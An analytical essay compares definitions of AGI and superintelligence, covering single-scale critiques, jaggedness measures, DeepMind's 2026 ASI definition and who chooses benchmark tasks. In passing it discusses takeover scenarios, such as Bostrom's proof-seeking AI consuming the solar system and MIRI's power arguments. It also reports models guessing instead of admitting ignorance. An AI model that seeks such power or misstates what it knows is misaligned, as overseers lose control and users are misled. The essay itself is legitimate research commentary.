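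All four verdicts of inconsistency, counting the duplicate OpenAI entry, are objections to the word "general". If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their standard "educated-adult AI", it would be consistent. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they describe the goal of a whole field, because people who think humans are general will aim only to imitate them. This is a fair warning about research priorities, but it doesn't show that the standard is incoherent.

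The usual definition of superintelligence avoids this problem because it doesn't describe human intelligence as general. LeCun says in the interview that he prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" to AGI for this reason. He has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in every domain. If people are specialised, outperforming them may even be easier, because they do poorly on tasks outside their range. A machine with sonar could easily outperform most people at finding moths in the dark and still be much worse at it than a bat.

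The superintelligence definition does less well on the other two tests. Outperforming people at every computable task isn't feasible, as Leike and Hutter's buddy environments show, so the definition has to restrict the tasks. And if "most economically valuable work" is too open-ended to assess, "all cognitive tasks" must be even more open-ended.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI) as a replacement for AGI. An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. A system could therefore qualify before it was good at any particular task, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence must already perform well.

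Focusing on learning helps because a checklist of skills goes out of date, whereas a machine that can learn any job quickly will cope with jobs that nobody has thought of yet. However, the definition of SAI still relies on human performance. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition for needing an endless list of tasks, but confirming that a system can exceed people at *any* task they can do would also require testing it on every such task. They also say that progress shouldn't be measured against human performance, but their definition uses it as the threshold.

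For tasks beyond human ability, the definition depends on usefulness, which Goldfeder and colleagues admit they haven't defined. They leave others to choose between standards such as economic value and social agreement. Bostrom's definition has the same gap, because it leaves "of interest" undefined. The gap also affects tasks that humans can do, because in Goldfeder and colleagues' abstract an SAI has to exceed people only at "anything important that we can do", while in their formal definition it has to exceed them at any task.

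Measuring speed of learning doesn't remove the need to weight tasks either. If one system learns chess in an hour and Korean in a week, and another does the reverse, somebody has to decide which task matters more. They also have to choose whether to count hours, examples or electricity. A system that has already been trained on a task without our knowledge will seem to learn it instantly. Chollet's definition guards against this by accounting for prior knowledge and experience, which the SAI measure as stated does not.

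Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best systems to be specialists, and say that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. They reason that a system with finite resources will do better on one task if it doesn't have to divide them among several. But skills often overlap, and the researchers acknowledge that training on several related tasks can help with each. For example, a broad dataset raised the success rate of Figure's robots from 9% to 56%, although no task in the test made up more than 1.9% of the data. This shows that training on one narrow task isn't always the best way to get good at it, though it doesn't show that learning to fold towels would help with proteins.

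### The standard for one person

LeCun thinks that people fall short of general intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) assume instead that people have it, and conclude that current language models do too. They define general intelligence as competence across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with more than superficial ability in each. Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, where the four academics work, explains that the definition doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual person has either.

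In February 2026, Chen and colleagues compared the evidence on AI models with three increasingly demanding levels of performance. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time in a Turing test, more often than they picked the actual humans. The second level includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models had reached the first two levels, and they don't think general intelligence requires the third.

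Both sides of the debate over whether human intelligence is general compare people with other animals. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people aren't general because they can't echolocate well. Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence can't require controlling eight arms independently, as an octopus does, because people can't do that. Both arguments are reasonable. Goldfeder and colleagues judge people against the range of possible tasks, while Chen and colleagues take people as the clearest example of general intelligence and work out its requirements from them.

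But even people who accept the human standard can disagree about whether AI meets it. In January 2026, a month before the article by Chen and colleagues, Hassabis said that AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). His definition covers almost every cognitive task that humans can do, far more than any one person can do. The Decoder reported that LeCun went further in May, saying that language models aren't intelligent at all because intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. This is stricter than the SAI measure, which allows some training if it is quick.

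The individual standard can also be too lenient. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that language models have no body by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who was plainly intelligent although he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They excuse the models' false statements because people also have false memories and biases. Each reply is reasonable alone, but they rely on different people. Hawking could remember last week, while GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. This method combines many people's weaknesses to defend a machine, much as Good's phrase "any man however clever" allows many people's strengths to be combined to defend humanity. It would be fairer to look for one person with all of the machine's gaps and ask whether we would still call that person generally intelligent.

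## The argument that minds cannot be placed on a single scale

Language models combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that people don't, so there may be no person whose overall ability matches a given model's. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we shouldn't try to place machines on a human scale. They reject what they call the *linear model*, in which every mind has a place on a line from less to more intelligent. Narrow AI is below people on this line, AGI is roughly level with them, and superintelligence is above. Any graph of intelligence rising exponentially relies on this model, because the vertical axis has to measure a single quantity.

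Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). Davis objected that Bostrom writes differential equations for intelligence although nobody has a useful measure of it, or even a definition, that works across animals. The writer Kevin Kelly went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium in 2017. Kelly argued that if there were a single scale, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and that no evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

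### Model X and Model Y

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as success at many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To measure this with one number, someone would have to divide mental work into types of task, give each a weight, measure performance and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a "Model X" that gives some mind a score of 3.56, and argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

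The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines several tests of AI models into an Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the index in September 2026 but 57 by November, because the firm had moved to a new version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A single score also hides differences between models. In September, GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index but led by 33% to 26% on a test of reasoning about long professional documents (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

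Measuring generality instead of intelligence still requires weighting the tasks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose this change and define *generality* as a model's expected performance over a probability distribution of tasks. The probability assigned to each task acts as its weight. They also show that a model with a higher score on the ARC-AGI puzzles doesn't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Which of two models is more general can therefore depend on how much weight the puzzles get.

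An arbitrary choice of weights can still be useful. Inflation figures depend on how much weight statisticians give to items such as bread and rent, and they base the weights on what households buy. An employer could similarly weight mental tasks by how much of its staff's work they make up. The resulting ranking would be sound for that employer, but it would not show that anyone else's ranking was wrong.

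Some rankings also hold under almost any choice of weights. Suppose a chess program scores 100 at chess and zero at everything else, while a person scores 50 at everything. The program has the higher average only if chess counts for more than half the total, and no sensible weighting of mental abilities gives chess that much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". Their argument is much stronger for two minds that each lead in many areas.

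A single scale would also be easier to defend if abilities rose and fell together, since the weight given to each ability would then hardly matter. A single ability score describes AI systems fairly well on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this extends to cognition as a whole. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, and they see no reason to think it depends on the same underlying ability as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of the scale would ignore a large part of what minds do.

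### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the single scale with a distinction between *familiar intelligence*, which resembles ours, and *strange intelligence*, which doesn't. Familiarity comes in degrees, and a dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's. A mind can be familiar outwardly, by acting as we do, or inwardly, by working as we do. The Turing test checks only for outward familiarity. They admit that these terms are human-centred, but think this is better than presenting a human-centred scale as objective.

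Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to fail in strange ways because it is the strangest intelligence they know of. Their main example is image recognition, where a program that has labelled a photograph correctly can be made to mislabel it by a change too small for people to see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to patterns in the images that people can't see, although critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the programs never understood what they were labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone and which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

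Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure on a few tasks doesn't show that a system lacks general ability, and that an excellent score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that it has any. Both conclusions seem right. But failing at a wide range of tasks does count against a system's generality, and they don't say how wide the range has to be. Without some limit, someone defending the system's generality could excuse any number of failures by calling them strange.

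Odd failures also matter more for superintelligence than for general ability. A system that fails at any task where people succeed does not meet a definition that requires outperforming humans at "all tasks", however impressive it is otherwise. The attacks on KataGo also showed that an opponent who knows about a strange weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel built their view on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI with a mix of superhuman skills and serious deficits a *savant system*. Schneider warns that such systems may never go through a stage of behaving like a normal person. Anyone waiting for that stage as a sign that superintelligence is near could miss it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, and think savant systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything. They expect people to keep some advantages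 as long as AI is built differently from brains. This prediction about machines doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale for minds.

### Better at everything without a scale

In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that Kelly's claim about the phrase "smarter than humans" combines two ideas. The first is that intelligence has many dimensions, and the second is that this makes it meaningless to call one mind smarter than another. Felten counters the second with an example from baseball. Playing center field requires running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, so nobody needs a formula for combining them to know who is the better player.

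One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The dominant mind then has the higher weighted average whatever the weights are, provided every task has a positive weight. The reverse also holds, because a mind that falls behind on even one task will have the lower average if that task gets enough weight. A machine that outperforms humans at every task therefore ranks above them even if there is no correct way to weight the tasks.

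A critic who rules out such a machine needs a reason to think nobody could build it. Kelly's reason is that engineering always involves trade-offs. Machines as a group can outdo people at any physical feat, but no one machine beats an average person at all of them. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, makes a similar argument about organisms. We can describe a "superorganism" that is fitter than every other species in every environment. It would tolerate heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks we can likewise define a superintelligence but could never build one.

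The analogy sets too high a bar, because the superorganism has to beat every species in its own niche, while a superintelligence only has to beat one species. A reader of Hoel's essay added that trade-offs become unavoidable only near the limit of what is possible, and people may be far from that limit. After all, people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. A computer can also hold many specialist programs and switch between them. Hoel has since acknowledged that single AI systems now do well at many tasks without switching, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

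### Dividing up arithmetic and writing

One of Felten's readers raised a better objection, asking whether we know the component skills of intelligence as we know the skills needed to play center field. If we don't, we have no agreed list of skills for judging whether a machine is ahead of humans.

The list of tasks matters because a system that outperforms a person on every task can stop doing so when one of those tasks is divided into narrower ones. Here are invented scores for a system and a person on two broad tasks, where each broad score is the average of the scores on two narrower tasks.

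| Task | System | Person |
|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | **90** | **80** |
| Exact calculation | 100 | 70 |
| Noticing an implausible answer | 80 | 90 |
| **Writing** | **80** | **70** |
| Clear instructions | 95 | 65 |
| Funny stories | 65 | 75 |

The system dominates the person on the two broad tasks. If we split either task, the system no longer dominates, although neither the system nor the person has changed.

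Splitting tasks in this way can end a system's dominance but never create it, because a system that is ahead on every narrow task is also ahead on their averages. A system that is ahead on the averages may still be behind on some of the narrow tasks. People can therefore deny that a machine is superintelligent by dividing tasks until it loses one, or declare it superintelligent by merging them.

The score for a broad task also depends on implicit weights for its parts. The table counts calculation and noticing implausible answers equally. If noticing them made up 80% of the arithmetic score, the system would score 84 and the person 86, so the system would lose its lead even with arithmetic still treated as one task. Dominance can be judged without weights only after someone has decided what counts as one task and how to score it.

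Dividing tasks very finely makes dominance almost impossible to show. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of beating a person at each task, and the results are independent. It has a 90% chance of winning all of 10 tasks, but only about one chance in 23,000 of winning all of 1,000. (If the list included every computable task, no agent could dominate another that ever acted differently, so the list must leave some tasks out.) Requiring a system to win only "virtually all" tasks solves this problem, but then the percentage it wins depends on how we divide them.

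### What "task" leaves out

Some human activities aren't tasks, so no way of dividing tasks will help with them. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's definition of superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor asks whether everything a human being does is a task. Playing with your child is intelligent behaviour, but Vallor says "you're doing it wrong" if you treat it as a search for the most efficient solution to a problem.

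A task needs a scoring rule. We could score parents' play with their children by how often the children laugh, but a parent trying to raise that score would no longer be playing. Vallor makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's standard of "economically valuable work", which leaves out anything without a market price.

Vallor also objects to the word "superhuman", arguing that we don't call a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us, and that Superman deserves the name because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely. The point about language is reasonable, but it doesn't affect definitions of superintelligence that mention only performance.

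The objection to "task" is more serious, because it means that a machine could outperform people at every task without outperforming them at everything intelligent they do. It is unclear how much intelligent activity the word leaves out. Most people can tell a good listener from a bad one, even though nobody keeps score in a conversation between friends, so comparison is sometimes possible without a scoring rule. Vallor agrees with Bengio that governments urgently need to regulate powerful, unreliable systems, and she does not think that the omission makes AI safe.

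### Proving, explaining and guessing

Recent AI results show that abilities we usually group together can occur separately. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

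Nobody can yet explain why the proof works. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version but got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, a person will have the better claim to have explained the Riemann hypothesis. A list with a single entry for "mathematics" would hide this difference between proving a result and explaining it.

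Factual knowledge can be split in the same way, into knowing facts and recognising when you don't know them. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models for accuracy on factual questions. But when the model couldn't answer correctly, it guessed 59% of the time instead of admitting it didn't know. These figures compare models with one another, and people guess too, so they don't show that people would do better.

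A rising overall score can also hide a decline on a particular test. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released at the same time, scored two points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index. But it scored 14 points lower on one of the firm's coding tests, because it left key facts out of its answers more often.

Williams asks whether the ability behind the Riemann proof extends beyond mathematics and coding, since models might settle the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, said people had named this result in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In Bostrom's 2014 book, an AI with the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computer hardware. The real proof arrived well before any machine could dismantle a planet, as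 we might expect if these abilities don't have to develop together. It also arrived long before many mathematicians expected (Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050), so we have little reason to be confident about which abilities will be slow to follow.

### Are the gaps closing?

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest a way to measure how uneven, or *jagged*, a model's performance is across tasks. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, capped at three in either direction. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these scores, which for two tasks is half the gap between the two scores. The Google DeepMind researchers illustrate the index with two of the company's models, using a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles.

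| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both and less uneven. It is also above the human average at both, so it dominates the average test-taker on this very short list even though its profile is still uneven. Such a profile rules out dominance only if its low points are below the human level.

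Two tasks can't establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. The limit of three standard deviations could also make a model's abilities look more even than they are. If a future model were ten standard deviations above people at mathematics and three above them at puzzles, its index would be 3.5 without the limit and zero with it. The index also depends on how the tasks are grouped, and the researchers warn that too few categories can hide important weaknesses.

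Plenty of evidence shows that particular gaps close quickly. Artificial Analysis reported in September that, on the same kind of test that measured GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing, the guessing rate of OpenAI's best models fell from 92% to 51% when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models master within months tests that the designers had expected to be challenging for years. According to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026), the same report observed that models could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "still can’t reliably tell time". That was in the spring, and newer models may well have improved since.

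Other gaps persist or come back. Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) that the puzzling, unhumanlike failures of language models remain even as the models have progressed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz had thought models were past this stage. GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate is also higher than GPT-6 Astra's (59% versus 51%), though the 59% figure comes from a newer version of the test.

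Both sides can find support in this record because people choose what to test next. Once models pass a test, researchers stop using it and look for one that models still fail, so there is always a current list of failures. As with Moravec's paradox, a fair test would require choosing a broad sample of tasks in advance and giving it to each new generation of models. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI could teach itself whatever it was bad at.

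### Levels and power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, accepts that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Its answer in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, is "No. But there are levels AI hasn’t reached." MIRI adds that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and yet there is a clear gap between people and chimpanzees.

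The comparison doesn't depend on the ladder that Kelly rejected, even though the word "levels" suggests one. Humans don't outperform chimpanzees at every task. Few people could find food in the forest at Bossou as well as the chimpanzees who live there, and Ayumu may still be better than people at remembering nine numerals. These abilities haven't given chimpanzees any say over what happens to their forests. If a machine had a similar advantage over people, it would be little comfort that we were still better at some tasks, such as telling funny stories.

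MIRI had already made the underlying argument in its 2015 reply to Davis, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI argued there that what matters about intelligence is its potential to solve practical problems and shape the future. Bostrom wrote that if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. MIRI therefore considers the single scale a simplification that Bostrom's argument does not depend on. As in Good's version, an intelligence explosion could start with a single ability, in this case programming.

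Davis had anticipated part of this reply. He expected Bostrom to call the single scale a simplification, and thought that the case for a *rapid* rise to superintelligence became much weaker without it. This objection has some merit, because on a single scale, a machine that gets better at programming automatically gets better at everything. Giving up the scale doesn't refute the argument, but the argument then needs evidence that gains in programming spread to persuasion, strategy and laboratory science. MIRI lists whether they do among the questions that need answers.

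Davis also doubted that more intelligence always brings more power, arguing that elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them, and that a faster computer only saves time. MIRI replied that saving time can be decisive, since a machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. It conceded that some discoveries might have to wait for a particle accelerator to be built, however fast the machine thinks.

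Morris and colleagues similarly think that systems that excel at the right tasks could transform society long before any system matches people at every task. But they expect a model with very poor memory or planning to have little effect, however good it is at mathematics. On this view, the tasks that matter are the ones a system needs to get something done, along with any it can't pay or persuade a person to do for it.

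Power is not easy to measure either, because it depends on what a system has access to. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a language model on a server in the desert, with no electricity, can't do anything. The same model with a bank account, a laboratory and a million copies of itself might be very powerful. MIRI tries to exclude such differences by using "intelligence" to mean the kind of power that doesn't depend on an agent's strength or surroundings. To measure intelligence in this sense, someone would have to give the machine and its human rivals comparable resources, and decide what counts as comparable for a person and a data centre.

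## Google DeepMind's 2026 attempt to make the definition precise

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 and revised it in November. They examine how AI might progress from AGI, which they equate with the median person's ability at most cognitive tasks, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Their definition of ASI specifies in unusual detail what resources the humans in the comparison get. Across virtually all tasks of human interest, an ASI must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

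This standard is so high that a system matching human experts at everything without surpassing them would fall between AGI and ASI. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines the terms differently. Its "full" AGI already has the combined abilities of large collections of top experts, and superintelligence exceeds that.

### What each clause is for

The words "virtually all tasks" rule out specialists such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

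The definition uses a large group of experts because an ASI might consist of millions of copies of one program working in parallel. If the standard were a single person, someone would have to decide whether those copies count as one machine or many. Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by allowing both sides to be collectives. The human side can also use whatever team size works best, including one person, so the group can leave the task of writing a novel to its best novelist.

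An ASI therefore need not contain any brilliant individual machine. Suppose a company can run 1,000 copies of a human-level AGI, and the number grows tenfold each year. After five years it can run 100 million. If enough copies cooperate well, they might outperform 20,000 experts. Bostrom's 1998 definition would probably exclude such a collective if, like the scientific community, it did worse than a single human brain in many fields.

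The 2010 cut-off keeps people from using an ASI as a tool. Given enough time, they could otherwise match an ASI at any task by building one and having it do the work. Experts limited to ten years and the technology of 2010 presumably couldn't build one, since the world's AI researchers did not do so between 2010 and 2020, even with steadily improving computers.

The cut-off still lets the experts use a lot of software. By 2010 no human could beat the best chess programs, so an ASI would have to outplay a team that had those programs and ten years to improve them. The standard at Go may also be well above any human player. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and 20,000 experts starting in 2010 could plausibly have built something similar, even on older computers.

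On other tasks, the cut-off makes the standard too easy to meet. Scientists first used CRISPR to edit genes in the 2010s, so the experts would have to invent the technique before they could use it. A graduate student with a current textbook could get the result sooner. The definition doesn't similarly limit what the machine knows or how much computing power it can use.

The definition doesn't say how quickly the machine has to work. On tasks where the only possible results are success and failure, such as proving a theorem, neither side outperforms the other if both can succeed, unless speed counts. A speed requirement would break such ties, but it couldn't apply to every task. A trial that follows patients for ten years takes ten years, and Genewein and colleagues list the need to run some experiments in real time among the limits on any ASI, because simulations of some experiments on living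 things or economies aren't accurate enough.

### A baseline of 200,000 person-years

If "tens of thousands" of people means 20,000, ten years of their work is 200,000 person-years per task. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 400 million hours, whereas METR needs about 160 hours to time people on a 40-hour task. At $100,000 per person-year, one task would cost $20 billion and a set of 100 tasks would cost $2 trillion. That would pay for only one attempt at each task, too few to show that the machine wins *reliably*.

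Even with unlimited money, nobody could hire the right experts, because they would have to forget everything they had learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues accept that their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks", and say that nobody knows how to design a finite, practical test of general superhuman intelligence.

We therefore need a substitute for the human baseline. One option is to compare what a machine achieves with what a research field of about 20,000 people, the size of some real fields, achieved between 2010 and 2020. The comparison would be unfair in both directions, because real fields had technology that improved every year but were much less coordinated than the imaginary group.

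Famous unsolved problems are another candidate. The human result is already known, since many people have tried to solve them and failed. Genewein and colleagues cite two OpenAI papers from autumn 2026. One shows that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The other disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are.

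Even these problems may have received less human effort than the definition requires. If the equivalent of 100 mathematicians had worked full time on the Riemann hypothesis for all of its 167 years, which is probably an overestimate, they would have spent 16,700 person-years on it, about a twelfth of the 200,000 in the definition. Solving such a problem is strong evidence that a machine can beat the human record on it, but weaker evidence that it could beat 20,000 mathematicians working together for a decade. Choosing problems because people failed to solve them also favours the machine, much as choosing household chores would favour people.

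Hassabis has suggested a different test, in which an AI is given only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and has to come up with general relativity. Genewein and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring an existing set of ideas and creating a new one. They put AI's new theorems in the first category and general relativity in the second.

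The Einstein test shows that the number of experts is a poor guide to how hard a task is. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first ideas about gravity to the finished theory, with some help from mathematicians. That is roughly a 25,000th of the effort the definition specifies, and it isn't obvious that 20,000 competent physicists would have finished the theory sooner. The test would also be hard to run, because developers would have to train a capable model without any text that revealed the answer.

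Scientific progress or economic growth might cover a wider range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-driven automation that fits a century of economic growth into a decade. For an economy that normally grows by 2% a year, this would mean growing by about 22% a year. Such growth would be hard to dismiss, but it would take years to measure and would depend on laws, factories and investment as well as on the machine's ability.

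### What the Legg–Hutter score contributes

Genewein and colleagues use Legg and Hutter's score over all computable tasks to give their definition some formal grounding, but say their use of it is "not literal". The score suggests a continuum of intelligence with AIXI at the top. They conclude they don't need an exact threshold for AGI or ASI, as long as the difference between the two is large.

They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. They warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, and mention giving other tasks less weight instead. But nobody can list the tasks people will care about in the future, and the theory doesn't help choose them.

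The theory therefore gives the definition fairly weak support. A higher score doesn't guarantee that a system beats experts at medicine or law, because simple environments determine nearly all of the score. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that two agents with similar scores can have very different abilities. The theory gives a reason to think that intelligence could go far beyond the human level, but the comparison with 20,000 experts determines what counts as superintelligence.

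### Levels of AGI and time-limited humans

The definition builds on an earlier DeepMind scheme that Legg also helped write. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
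| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish |

A *general* system at Level 5 is an ASI. In 2023 the most advanced general systems, including ChatGPT, were at Level 1.

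From Level 2 upwards, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For instance, they compare its English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible, but it makes Level 2 much harder to reach in heart surgery than in writing emails. A system needs to reach a given level on only *most* tasks, so a Level 5 system could still be worse than people at a substantial minority of them. The scale ends at "better than everyone", so a machine that narrowly beats the world's best gets the same level as one that is far ahead. Comparing the machine with large groups of experts adds another step to the scale.

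The levels treat generality as all or nothing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five grades of generality based on how many kinds of task an AI agent has mastered. Gabriel also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which doesn't use those grades in its definition.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to the levels, proposes a list of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match and a way to evaluate systems on them. This makes the set of tasks more definite. But a list of human abilities is more useful for recognising AGI than for recognising superintelligence, because a superintelligence might owe its advantage to abilities people don't have.

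In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses time instead of percentiles. He calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI has to found a startup or make scientific discoveries. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to becoming one-minute AGIs.

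METR's horizon also uses human time, but it is based on how often a model succeeds, whereas Ngo's measure requires the machine to outperform the experts. Neither measure counts the years of preparation behind a quick answer, such as the decades of practice that let a chess grandmaster choose a good move in one second.

To cover superhuman ability, Ngo adds a number of people, n. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t, and Ngo thinks of superintelligence as a (one year, eight billion)-AGI. That is eight billion person-years of work, 40,000 times as much as in the DeepMind definition. Ngo's standard isn't necessarily harder, though, because some work has to happen in sequence. Eight billion people can't complete a ten-year experiment in one year, but the experts in the DeepMind definition have enough time to finish it.

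Ngo argues that one year is enough because people can almost always break longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. If so, giving the experts ten years adds little except more labour. The 2010 cut-off, however, avoids a problem with Ngo's standard, which doesn't limit people's tools and includes every AI company as part of humanity. If those companies were within a year of building a superintelligence, no existing machine could meet Ngo's standard.

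### Filling in the blanks

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is more exact than either Ngo or DeepMind about what counts as better. It groups tasks into families and compares the machine with teams of experts in each. The margin for a family is

m = average lead / (s / √n)

where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the machine's lead across them. The machine wins a family if m is at least some threshold, such as 2, and a superintelligence has to win every family.

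Suppose the machine leads by an average of 3 points and s is 10. With 25 tasks, m is 1.5 and the machine fails. With 100 tasks, m is 3 and it passes. With 10,000 tasks, a lead of 0.3 points would also give an m of 3. The formula measures how confident we can be that a lead exists, so a tiny lead is sufficient if there are enough tasks, whereas most people who say that a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" humans mean that its lead is large.

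The four definitions fill in the blanks as follows.

| Definition | Tasks | Humans | Better | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | most cognitive tasks | every individual | outperforms | none given |
| Ngo | cognitive tasks | eight billion people together | beats | one year |
| *Kardashev-Style Scale* | every family in the test | teams of experts | statistically significant lead | same test, equipment and price limits |
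| Genewein and colleagues | virtually all tasks of human interest | tens of thousands of experts | reliably outperforms | ten years, 2010 technology |

Genewein and colleagues specify the humans and their working conditions far more fully than Good or Bostrom did. They are less exact about what counts as better, because they don't say how often a machine must win to count as reliable. They hardly specify the tasks. "Virtually all tasks of human interest" is close to the wording of Bostrom's 2014 book and raises the same questions about how to divide up tasks and which ones matter.

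### Who picks the tasks

Leaving the tasks open gives whoever chooses them a lot of power over the result. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026), Aguilera Briones made this objection to claims that AGI has arrived because AI outperforms people at many tasks. Such a claim can only be as general as its list of tasks, and "the task set is chosen by the party making the claim". A company could test its system on 200 tasks, publish the 150 it won, and truthfully report that it beat the experts on every published task.

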